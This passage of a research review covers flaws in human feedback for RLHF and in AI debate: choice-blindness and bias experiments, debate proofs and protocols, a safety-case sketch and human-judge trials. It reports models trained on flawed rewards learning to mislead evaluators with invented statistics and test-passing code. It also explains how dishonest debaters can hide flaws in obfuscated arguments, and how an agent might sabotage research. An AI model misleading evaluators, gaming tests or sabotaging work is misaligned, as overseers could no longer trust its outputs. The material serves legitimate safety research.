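- Another learned from labels on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two AI models.
- For the programs, the reward was passing the two easiest tests. In a pilot, people had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so this reward imitated what they checked.

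Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to check each answer against the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to check each program and could run their own tests.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
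|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

People approved of the models more after training, but the models were barely more accurate, if at all. With the Chatbot Arena reward, accuracy fell from about 52% to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two answers. The model solved roughly 35% of the programming problems before training. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training.

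Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, so a few gullible evaluators do not explain the result. Reduced effort does not explain it either, since people checking the programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

In another run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only for being correct. Its accuracy improved, and the share of wrong outputs that people approved rose much less than under the flawed rewards. This suggests that the model learned to mislead because of the flaws in the reward, not because of reinforcement learning itself.

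The trained model misled people in several ways. It argued consistently for the answer it chose, whereas before training it sometimes switched to defending the other answer partway through. It had invented evidence before training too, but its inventions became more convincing, and one evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

The trained model's programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs had become good at passing. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set despite failing the first test the evaluator wrote.

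Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the model's incorrect programs from its internal activity. Their method did little better than chance, although a similar one had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared.

### A dispute about the set-up

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training had left the model little choice but to mislead. They found that the code cut each passage to a small fraction of its length. GPT-4o judged that in more than 85% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer from what remained. The reward models did not see the passage at all, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right.

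Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena run but gave both models the full passage. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

The critics published a reply from Wen and colleagues alongside their critique. Wen's team defended leaving out the passage, saying they had done it deliberately to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They said they had never told the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so, and that they had not intended the model's effect on people.

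The critique weakens the claim that this happens in standard RLHF, because a developer would normally give the model the text it is asked about. It does not weaken the human results, because the evaluators had the passage and the trained model still fooled them more often. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or the programming run. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the programming effect.

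Both results are consistent with a simple explanation, that a model learns whichever way of winning approval is easier for it. Models learned to give the right answer when they could find it, and otherwise to make wrong answers convincing. If this is correct, the danger is greatest on questions that are hard for both the model and the people judging it. Wen and colleagues' experiment is the most direct evidence that optimising a model on human answers teaches it to exploit the errors in them, but it does not show how often this happens in commercial training.

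### How the question shapes the label

Survey researchers have long treated answers as depending on both the question and the person. Several studies suggest the same is true of preference labels. Wu cites work by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues in which simple changes to wording or display shifted people's preferences.

Hosking and colleagues found a similar effect. Overall ratings were more closely related to errors among workers who had first gone through a list of possible errors than among workers who hadn't seen the list. A developer who wants accuracy to count for more could therefore ask about it first. But leaving out the list isn't neutral, since people without one still rate by something, such as fluency.

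The order of the options also affects which one people choose. In an old experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, which Wu describes, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned position as a reason. Developers can show the responses in random order, as Wu did. Labellers may still favour one side, but this no longer favours one kind of response, so the error averages out. Random order does not remove the effects of length or confidence, because these are properties of the response itself.

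The answer options can make labels show preferences that people don't have. If two responses are equally good and the form has no "equal" button, the labeller has to pick one. Some will pick at random. If others break the tie by, say, choosing the longer response, the reward model learns that longer is better, even though those labellers had no preference.

Pay affects answers too. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, evaluators who claimed to be certain earned $9 if they were right and $1 if they were wrong. Claiming 75% confidence earned $4 if right and $2 if wrong, and saying "unsure" earned $2. Someone with no idea whether a program worked could expect an average of $5 for claiming certainty, $3 for claiming 75% confidence and $2 for honestly saying "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the stated confidence as a true probability.

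Tired or overloaded labellers are likely to take shortcuts. Hosking and colleagues showed two responses at a time because they expected people to lose concentration if they had to read five. Fatigue does the most harm when labellers stop checking facts and judge responses by their tone.

Finally, the labels depend on who gives them. Wen and colleagues trained 45 people for the question task and dropped ten, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued. They also hired 20 students to evaluate programs and kept only half, dropping those who cheated or were careless. Their evaluators were therefore probably more careful than the anonymous users who label answers on public websites, often after a minute or less. On questions of taste or politics, equally careful labellers from different groups may also give different answers.

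### People who defend a choice they did not make

Wu's 2026 experiment used a method from psychology called choice blindness to test whether labellers know what they have chosen. In the original version, people picked the more attractive of two faces, then the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph and asked for their reasons. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

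In Wu's version, 50 online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and wrote reasons for some of their choices. For four of the 20 pairs, the page that asked for reasons showed the response the worker had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. Workers objected to 18 of these 200 swaps, or 9%. Thirty-nine workers objected to none.

For example, one participant compared two answers to the question of why Lucifer is called the morning star, and preferred the one that explained the link with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for its "specific and accurate information".

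Such cases were a minority. In 21% of swaps, the participant's reasons matched the response they had rejected. In 34.5%, the reasons matched the original choice, so the participant had remembered it and may not have read the new text carefully. In another 35.5%, the reasons were too vague to match either response, such as "Good response. I like it." After the task, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who had never objected. Some participants may have stayed silent out of politeness or because they wanted to get on with the task.

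Wu's experiment shows that asking labellers to explain their choices afterwards is a weak check on those choices, because some people will justify either response. Wu also concludes that people partly construct their preferences while answering, which is a broader claim than the experiment supports. Participants made each choice before the swap, so the experiment doesn't show that the recorded labels were wrong, or that people would have chosen differently if asked again. Wu lists repeated questioning as future research.

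Wu also tested how unreliable labels affect a reward model, using labels from HH-RLHF rather than from the participants. Wu reversed between 10% and 50% of these labels at random and trained reward models of two sizes. For the smaller model, reversing 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of better and worse responses. For the larger model, it took 33%. Developers could easily miss this, because the usual quality check is accuracy on test pairs, which fell by only 4.5 percentage points for the smaller model when 30% of labels were reversed.

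Randomly reversed labels can nearly halve the gap between two options' scores without changing which one ranks higher. Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B, which corresponds to a gap of 2.2 in the Bradley-Terry formula. If 16% of labels are then reversed at random, about 77% still favour A, and the gap shrinks to about 1.2. A stays ahead as long as fewer than half the labels are reversed.

Errors do more harm when they are concentrated on pairs of responses with close scores. Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps, which nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Labellers probably do make most of their mistakes on close pairs. But reversing every label on those pairs overstates the danger, because a labeller who can't tell two responses apart will still get about half of them right.

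In the last step, Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to a request. When half the labels were reversed, which left them with no information, the picks were no better than random. The reward model's scores still kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, so a rising reward during training is not evidence that the outputs are improving.

The problem remained when AI judges replaced people. Wu told fifteen language models that they had chosen the response they had actually rejected. Nine almost always objected, as long as their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. But when Wu correctly stated a model's choice, called the other response much better and asked the model to reconsider, the typical model switched about 91% of the time.

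### Correcting for the labeller's mistakes

If developers cannot prevent mistakes, they can try to model them and correct for them. The usual way is to add a rationality parameter, β, to the choice formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B))

A higher β means people choose the better response more reliably. If response A's score is 1 higher than response B's, people choose A 50% of the time when β is 0, 73% when β is 1, and 88% when β is 2. Developers normally give every label the same β.

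Developers cannot determine β from labels alone. A person who chooses A over B 88% of the time may have a β of 1 and value A 2 points more than B, or have a β of 2 and value A 1 point more. The same choices fit a person with a β of −1 who values B 2 points more but usually chooses the option they value less. The last explanation sounds absurd only because of what we already believe about people.

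Armstrong and Mindermann argued more generally that someone's choices alone aren't enough to determine both what the person wants and how the person makes mistakes. Looking for the simplest explanation doesn't help much, because "people want whatever they choose" is simpler than any account that includes biases, and it treats every bias as a value.

The same labels can favour either response, depending on the developer's assumptions. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer a confident response to a hesitant one, a gap of about 0.4 in apparent value. If the developer assumes that a confident tone adds 0.2 to a response's apparent value, the confident response is still better by 0.2. If the developer assumes it adds 0.6, the hesitant response is better by 0.2.

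Results are usually less sensitive to other assumptions. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This raises the estimated gap only from 0.85 to 0.96 on a pair where 70% of labels favour A, but from about 2.8 to about 4.5 where 94% do, because the assumption makes near-unanimous labels look even more one-sided than they are.

Developers therefore need information from outside the labels. They can measure how much a confident tone misleads people on questions with known answers, as Hosking and colleagues did, and assume that it misleads them equally elsewhere. They can also tell people about a suspected bias and see whether their answers change. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Chan, Critch and Dragan that explicitly modelling people's irrationality can recover their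 goals better than assuming they are rational.

### A separate weight for each label

Earlier researchers varied β with the labeller's expertise or the difficulty of the question. Horter and colleagues propose setting β for each label according to how likely the chosen response is to reflect a bias. This keeps the labels of people who answered a misleading question well.

One of their examples is the Linda problem, a puzzle by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. Linda studied philosophy and cares about social justice, and people have to say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Under the proposal, a label that favours the second answer would get a low β, while one that favours the first would keep a high β.

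A language model estimates D, the probability that a bias influenced the label, and a formula turns this into the new parameter:

β = σ(k(θ − D))

θ is the level of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply β falls. For example, with k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a label with a 20% chance of bias gets a β of 0.95, and one with an 80% chance gets 0.05. When training begins, the second label therefore affects the scores about a twentieth as much as the first.

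Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions that psychologists and AI researchers had designed to provoke biases. They generated the labels artificially, with three biased labels for every correct one. With the same β for every label, the trained model gave the correct answer about 2% of the time on the larger dataset. With a separate β for each label, it was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the same model before this training.

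The low score with a uniform β was predictable. If three labels favour the wrong answer and one favours the right answer, any equal weighting gives the wrong answer the higher score. The right answer can score higher only if its label has more than three times the weight of each of the others. Horter and colleagues' method still reached 53.5% with five biased labels for every correct one.

The result shows that the correction works when something can recognise the biased labels, but not that errors can be detected from the labels alone. Here, the biased labels were identified using the language model that estimated D and a small set of answers with known biases, 20 for each type, which were used to correct that model where its judgments were consistently backwards. For the 21 types of bias that the language model detected with more than 85% accuracy, the trained model improved by more than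 80 percentage points over training with a uniform β. For the four types it detected with less than 55% accuracy, there was almost no improvement.

Nobody has shown that the method works on labels from real people, whose mistakes don't occur in a fixed ratio and aren't limited to questions designed to mislead them. Horter and colleagues also acknowledge a risk of paternalism, since the method uses a language model to discount what people said they preferred. They defend this by saying they do it only for biases that psychologists have established through long-running experiments. Many everyday labels concern tact, tone or politics, where no experiment has settled which choice is the mistake.

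## Systematic judge error in the theory of debate, 2020 to 2026

Horter and colleagues' method discounts some labels after people give them. Debate theorists instead ask how reliable people's answers must be for the right side to win. The original theory assumed that people answer every question correctly. Later versions allow random mistakes, and in 2025 Irving proposed a way to allow some systematic ones.

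### A weak checker and two powerful debaters

The theory grew out of the study of interactive proofs, in which a weak computer, the verifier, questions a powerful but untrusted one, the prover. With the right questions, the verifier can catch a false answer to a problem it couldn't solve itself. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the main results about a single prover hold only for tasks with an exact mathematical definition. They fail for tasks that depend on a black box, a source of answers, such as human judgment, whose workings nobody can inspect. A verifier can still check these tasks if two provers compete, as they do in debate.

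In the theoretical version of debate, Alice defends an answer and Bob attacks it. They narrow the dispute until one small question is left, which a person answers. Debate is meant to reach the same outcome as a much longer procedure, in which people judge every possible line of argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) calls this longer procedure M. Debate is used instead because M would take far too much work to run.

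For example, M might have a lawyer check all 1,000 clauses of a contract. In a debate, Bob points to the clause he considers faulty and the lawyer reads only that one. If Bob always finds the faulty clause, the debate gives the same verdict as M with a thousandth of the reading. But if the lawyer consistently misreads a certain kind of clause, both M and a perfectly played debate approve bad contracts.

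A proof about debate therefore shows that debate agrees with M, but M is right only if people judge the final questions well enough. The debaters must also be able to find the decisive flaw. To guarantee this, the 2018 theory assumed they had unlimited computing power.

### A judge who reasons perfectly but has limited patience

A judge can fail even without bias or faulty reasoning. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, evaluate debate rules by how far the winning answer is from the truth when both debaters play as well as possible. The rules promote truth if that distance is zero whatever the facts are.

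In their simplest model, the world is a list of facts and each argument reveals one of them. Debaters do not lie, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge can check one fact. The judge starts with accurate beliefs about how likely each fact is and updates them correctly, but hears only a fixed number of arguments. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

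Suppose, under these rules, that a lamp is on if an odd number of three switches are up, and that each switch is equally likely to be up or down. To someone who has seen only two switches, the chance that the lamp is on is still 50%. The lamp is on, and the judge will hear two arguments from each side. Alice says the lamp is on and reveals two switches. Bob says the chance is 50% and reveals two facts about the weather. The judge ends up at 50%, so Bob wins. Alice needs three turns to win, because Bob will never reveal the last switch.

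Kovařík and Carey argue that practical debates contain the same incentives to confuse the judge or to stall. The judge's mistake in this example is systematic because every judge with the same patience would make it on every question of this kind. Debate favours the truth here only if one honest debater can present all the decisive facts in the time allowed.

### Obfuscated arguments

Real debaters have limited computing power, which a dishonest one can exploit. In *Debate update*, a December 2020 follow-up to the report on physics debates, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this an obfuscated argument. They had no fix for it and thought it might be an important limitation of both debate and iterated amplification.

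In the standard example, Alice claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Alice divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Bob knows that exactly one of these ten claims is false but has to guess which, and Alice then divides the range he picks into ten smaller ones.

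Suppose that after three divisions a range is short enough for the judge to check. There are then 1,000 ranges, and only one contains the factor. Bob reaches it with a probability of 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or once in 1,000 debates. In the other 999, the judge checks a range, correctly finds no factor, and rules for Alice.

The judge answers every question correctly, yet the wrong side wins 99.9% of the time. Measuring how accurately people answer the final questions would not reveal the problem. Judges cannot solve it by distrusting long arguments, because an honest Alice could present the same ranges if the number really were prime. In this example, the judge could run the quick test instead of listening to the debate, but most disputes have no such test.

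### Writing out the whole argument

One reply is to make Alice write out her entire argument in steps that a person could judge. This is the basis of doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023. In its simplest form, the procedure has three steps:

1. Alice writes down every step of her reasoning.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. A person judges that step, and the side the person agrees with wins.

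Obfuscation no longer works, because Bob can go through the whole argument and judge each step as a person would. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved that the honest side can always win this way. For a task that takes T steps, the honest side needs computing time roughly proportional to T log T, even if the dishonest side has unlimited time. This is only slightly more than doing the task itself. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is.

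They also extended the proof to questions on which people disagree. In one example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice has to leave out studies with clear flaws. She leaves one out and predicts that 75% of raters would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, raters judge the study. Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%, and otherwise loses.

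This version needs an extra condition, because small errors can accumulate over a long argument. If no answer's probability changes by more than some amount, the probability of the conclusion must change by less than K times that amount. K is high for an argument in which every step must hold. For example, if 100 judgments must all come out "yes" and each does so 99.9% of the time, the argument succeeds about 90% of the time. If each probability falls by one percentage point, to 98.9%, the argument succeeds about 33% of the time. The conclusion's probability has fallen by about 57 points, so K is at least 57.

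The number of human answers needed grows with K², and it can be large even when K is small. With K = 1, Alice loses if her prediction is off by 1/600 or more, and the published formula requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question. The result shows that the number of answers need not grow with the length of the argument, but nobody could carry out this version as written.

The proof covers random error, because it lets people's answers vary, but not systematic error. If 75% of raters wrongly see a flaw in a sound study, Alice wins by predicting their mistake. In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras left open what happens when people are wrong about some questions.

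Writing out the whole argument also gives up much of the convenience of debate. To defend a large program, Alice would have to document how and why every part of it works. An AI system may have learned a useful rule of thumb from millions of examples, and the reasoning behind it might be too long to write out in a form people could judge.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let Alice leave most of the argument unwritten again but change who has to find the mistake. Bob no longer has to say which subclaim is false. He only states how likely each one is to be true, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong. The protocol works as follows:

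1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states a probability that the answer is yes. Alice's chance of a small reward is the probability that Bob gave to her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob states how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
4. Software draws a combination at random from Bob's probabilities and works out whether it would make the claim true. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
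5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
6. For the last subclaim, a person's answer takes the place of the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise each round, so he cannot gain by giving false probabilities early and honest ones later.

In the prime-number example, Bob says the number is certainly not prime. When Alice presents her ten ranges, he says exactly one of her claims is false and each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. These estimates agree with his first answer, so Alice gains nothing from comparing them. If she picks a claim at random and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, which averages to zero. She could profit only if she knew where the factor was.

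The protocol makes an honest prover's task harder. Suppose the number really is prime but Bob gives the same estimates, insisting that one range contains a factor. Alice's claims are all true, but each of Bob's estimates is off by only a tenth. After three rounds of this, he gives the last range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor, so he loses almost nothing on the final check. Alice therefore needs an argument that does not depend on every subclaim being true.

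Such an argument is called stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most δ, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρδ. Suppose an argument concludes that a drug works because most studies, eight of twelve, found that it does. Overturning any two of the eight leaves a tie and changes the conclusion. If the two are chosen at random, each of the eight changes with probability 1/4, so ρ = 4. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, overturning one at random changes the conclusion, but each subclaim changes with probability only 1/10, so ρ = 10.

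Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two main results, in which d is the number of times that Alice splits a claim:

- If Alice answers honestly, can answer all her own subclaims and uses a stable argument, she can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- For every strategy that Alice might use, there is one for Bob that holds her expected payoff to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but only by a limited factor.

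Alice therefore earns most by being right. With ρ = 4 and three splits, an honest Alice can expect a payoff of at least 1/256. Researchers could also tell that training had not worked if the payoff fell below the expected level. The second result holds even if Alice's argument is unstable. An unstable argument can make the protocol reject a true answer, but it does not help Alice win with a false one.

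To guarantee that Alice is right more than 95% of the time in this example, the proof requires that stability fail on at most 1 question in 25,600, and that at most 1 in 25,600 have subclaims that Alice cannot answer. The amount of computation Bob needs includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but not that training would find it, because the proof constructs the strategy from the correct answers, which nobody has. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version by changing the definition of stability.

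Stability also limits the damage from random human error. If people get each final question wrong with a probability δ of 0.1%, and ρ is 4, the error can grow to at most 0.4% after one level of the argument, 1.6% after two and 6.4% after three. But if people always get a question wrong, δ is 100% and the limit doesn't rule out any conclusion.

### When people are wrong on a fraction ε of questions

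In May 2025, Irving proposed a way to protect debate against systematic errors. People may be wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and nobody knows which ones. If H(x) is a person's answer to question x, the assumption is:

P(H(x) is wrong) ≤ ε, for x drawn from a distribution μ

Here μ describes how often each question comes up. If researchers already know about a kind of mistake, they can deal with it separately.

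Irving's protocol lets Bob choose a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the debate uses a person's answer to a question in that set, Bob can replace it with any answer he likes. Alice wins only if her argument survives these replacements. The real errors in people's answers also fit into a set of that size, so an argument that survives the worst set Bob can choose would survive the real errors too.

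The protection depends on the choice of μ. Suppose people get 1% of ordinary questions wrong, and nearly all their mistakes are on one rare type of question, such as those about an unusual statistical test. A dishonest debater gains nothing from questions that people answer correctly, so training rewards it for steering towards this type. If half of the final questions in trained debates are of this type, people may get about half of all final questions wrong, although their error rate on ordinary questions is still 1%. Researchers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but may not know the distribution of ordinary questions. Whichever distribution they choose as μ, they would still have to assume that the error rate is below ε.

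Bob's set would usually be too large to write down. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob after the question is known but before the debate begins. Whenever a person's answer is needed, the copy decides whether to reject it, then resets so that its choices do not depend on the course of the debate. Researchers also test the copy on questions drawn from μ to check that it does not reject too many.

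The copy would have to work out its strategy in advance, which could be very hard. Irving considered building the set gradually during the debate but did not know how, because different branches of an argument can lead to the same question. His claim that Alice wins exactly when her argument survives any ε-fraction of errors also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. He was unsure how much of the claim would hold for realistic debaters.

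In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone would set ε. Irving wanted an assumption that experiments could verify, but many of the questions people would have to answer have no known correct answer to check theirs against.

Irving replied that people can sometimes give more accurate answers with more time, more expertise or a larger team. If researchers know μ, they can use these better answers to estimate how often ordinary judges are wrong. This estimate would miss mistakes that the experts share. His other suggestion, which he admitted "isn't amazing", was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. This would show how much protection is possible without stopping useful work, but not how much is needed.

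Wei Dai also suspected that Bob would be too powerful. He compared the situation to a debate about whether a particular computer program ever stops running. Questions about that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob could reject every answer that matters. The same would apply to a debate about a single rare disease. Researchers could avoid this by measuring ε only over the questions relevant to each debate, but they would then need to show that people's error rate is low in every debate, not just on average.

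In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) propose a way to check an AI system without a second debater, using this stricter kind of limit. They doubt that developers can count on two AI systems having equal abilities and one of them telling the truth. They show that a single prover is enough if the task is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the human answers behind it change.

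The prover reports the answers that people would give, and the verifier checks a random sample with real people. Suppose ε is 1%. If the prover has falsified more than 1% of the answers, a sample of 500 will expose it more than 99% of the time. If it has falsified fewer, the result is still correct. The full protocol also checks that the prover combined the answers properly. The protocol cannot work for tasks where the result depends on every answer, because the verifier would have to check them all.

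Sampling checks the prover's report against people's answers, so it cannot reveal a mistake that people share. Those mistakes count toward the same 1%. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer of several people. Rephrasing may help if the wording caused the mistake, but a majority helps only if people make different mistakes. Voudouris, Witte and Akata also warned in 2026 that judges' errors could undermine debates that split claims into subclaims, and suggested using juries.

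### Judges in a debate safety case

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system will be safe where people plan to use it. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. They do not think that anyone could make the argument convincingly with current techniques. It rests on four claims:

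1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. The company's set-up can tolerate that error rate.

The second claim depends most directly on judges. As in the 2018 proposal, a model would replace the human judges in most debates. The claim requires a limit on how often people are systematically wrong and another on how often the model's judgments differ from theirs. If the limits were 1% and 2%, up to 3% of the judgments used in training could be wrong.

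The second claim also depends on M being a good way of finding the truth, and M can fail even when people answer every final question correctly. Alice might use a word in different senses in two subclaims, as the dishonest debater did with "the iceberg" in the physics debates. A judge who sees only one subclaim cannot notice the switch. Cross-examination would catch it, but prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination.

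The other claims depend on judges less directly. An agent that plays the game perfectly does more harm if the judges reward the wrong answers, so the first claim is reassuring only if the second is true. Training during use relies on the same judgments, so it would preserve their systematic errors. The fourth claim uses the error rate in a calculation. If the agent takes 10,000 actions, an error rate of 0.1% means about 10 bad ones, but if the true rate is 1%, there will be about 100. If sabotage takes at least 50 bad actions, the set-up would be safe in the first case but not in the second.

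Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure. They restrict the agent to research questions that do not involve value judgments, partly because they expect people to have fewer systematic biases there. They suggest using trial debates to compare people's verdicts with known answers in fields such as mathematics. In other fields, researchers could look for known biases but might miss undiscovered ones. Even if researchers could measure the error rate, they would not know how low it has to be.

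### What experiments would have to measure

The proofs and the safety case leave several numbers for experiments to supply:

| Quantity | Why the theory needs it |
|---|---|
| How often people are wrong on the final questions that trained debaters ask | This is ε on the questions that matter |
| How many of those mistakes remain after more time, expert help or rewording | It helps separate systematic error from random error |
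| How often a model that imitates judges departs from their answers | Its errors add to those of people |
| How much a conclusion changes when a few answers change | It determines K, ρ and whether a task is robust |
| How often debaters know that an argument is flawed but cannot find the flaw | It shows how common obfuscated arguments are |
| How many wrong answers the set-up can tolerate | It determines how small ε has to be |

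The first measurement would be practical if researchers knew the correct answers. To show with 95% confidence that human judges are wrong less than 1% of the time, they would need about 300 independent questions judged without a mistake, or about 3,000 for a limit of 0.1%. The questions would have to come from debaters that had already trained against these judges, for the reason Irving and Askell gave in 2019.

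Earlier experiments provide little evidence of how often people would be wrong about a single subclaim at the end of a long argument, or how much one such mistake would change the result. Most of them, as Buhl and colleagues note, used the QuALITY stories and simple debates that did not break claims down very far. Those experiments measured accuracy as the share of whole debates that judges got right.

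## Trials of human judges against prior beliefs and rhetoric, 2025 to 2026

In the hidden-text experiments, judges had no opinion about a story before the debate. People who supervise AI systems will often have an opinion already, and a debater who wants to win can appeal to it or use style to hide weak evidence. Two recent trials tested whether debate helps people with mistaken beliefs. A third tested whether slanted speeches change people's verdicts.

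### Judges who disagreed about COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, researchers chose 68 judges from 650 candidates. Half of the judges held mainstream scientific views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical of those views. They judged 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. The claims addressed specific questions, like whether homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones.

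The debaters and consultants were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o and could cite reference sources. Judges first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. After three rounds in which they could ask questions, they answered again.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancy sessions, in which judges heard a single adviser. Each judge completed several sessions, so there were fewer independent judgments than sessions.

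Debate helped both groups by about the same amount. Judges with mainstream views improved from 64.2% to 71.1%, and sceptics from 62.0% to 69.0%. The figures in the paper's abstract, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, are debate's lead over consultancy, not the improvement from before to after a debate. The lead was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them worse (63.4% to 55.9%), while sceptics did somewhat better after it (59.3% to 64.3%). This difference between the groups may be due to chance (p = 0.13).

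A lone consultant could persuade judges of either right or wrong answers. Judges who started out wrong ended up right 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the correct answer, and judges who started out right gave up the correct answer 51% of the time when the consultant argued for a wrong one. Having an opponent in the discussion made the second kind of switch less common. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

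Debate also made judges' confidence less misleading. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. The debate judges did only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%, because they were often wrong when they felt sure.

The trial is a weaker test of mistaken beliefs than its design suggests. Before the debates, sceptical judges were right almost as often as those with mainstream views. Their general opinions about the pandemic seem to have had little effect on how they judged such specific claims, so the debates rarely had to overcome those opinions.

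The researchers also asked GPT-4o to judge debates while playing a person with the same age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19 as one of the human judges. With a profile, it was right 78.5% of the time if the debaters knew the profile and 77.3% if they did not. Without a profile, it was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as people.

The profiles made GPT-4o more accurate, but they did not make its verdicts more like those of the people it was playing. After debates, the models with profiles reached the same verdict as people 66.1% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4o without a profile (67.9%). Two judges who are right 78.5% and 70.1% of the time would agree on about 61% of claims even if their mistakes were unrelated. The errors GPT-4o makes with a profile are therefore a poor guide to people's errors, which weakens the case for using it in place of human judges.

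### Unfamiliar scientific topics

Carro and colleagues tested mistaken beliefs more directly, in experiments with 507 participants. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules and exascale computers. For each topic, they wrote a true and a false general statement, followed by ten pairs of specific statements that fitted them.

For example, people who believe that no aircraft can reliably fly faster than sound are likely to accept that the United States only paid for research into supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and to reject the true statement that it banned them. In the debate on this question, one debater pointed to Concorde, which was carrying passengers by 1976, and the other replied that nobody can ban something that does not exist.

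The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. Participants chose a specific statement, read one debate and chose again. The table compares the accuracy of these participants and the COVID-19 judges before and after each procedure.

| Procedure | Judges with mainstream or correct general beliefs | Judges with sceptical or incorrect general beliefs | All judges |
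|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 64.2% → 71.1% | 62.0% → 69.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 63.4% → 55.9% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Science, debate | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Science, consultancy | 60.4% → 58.3% | 37.5% → 34.4% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

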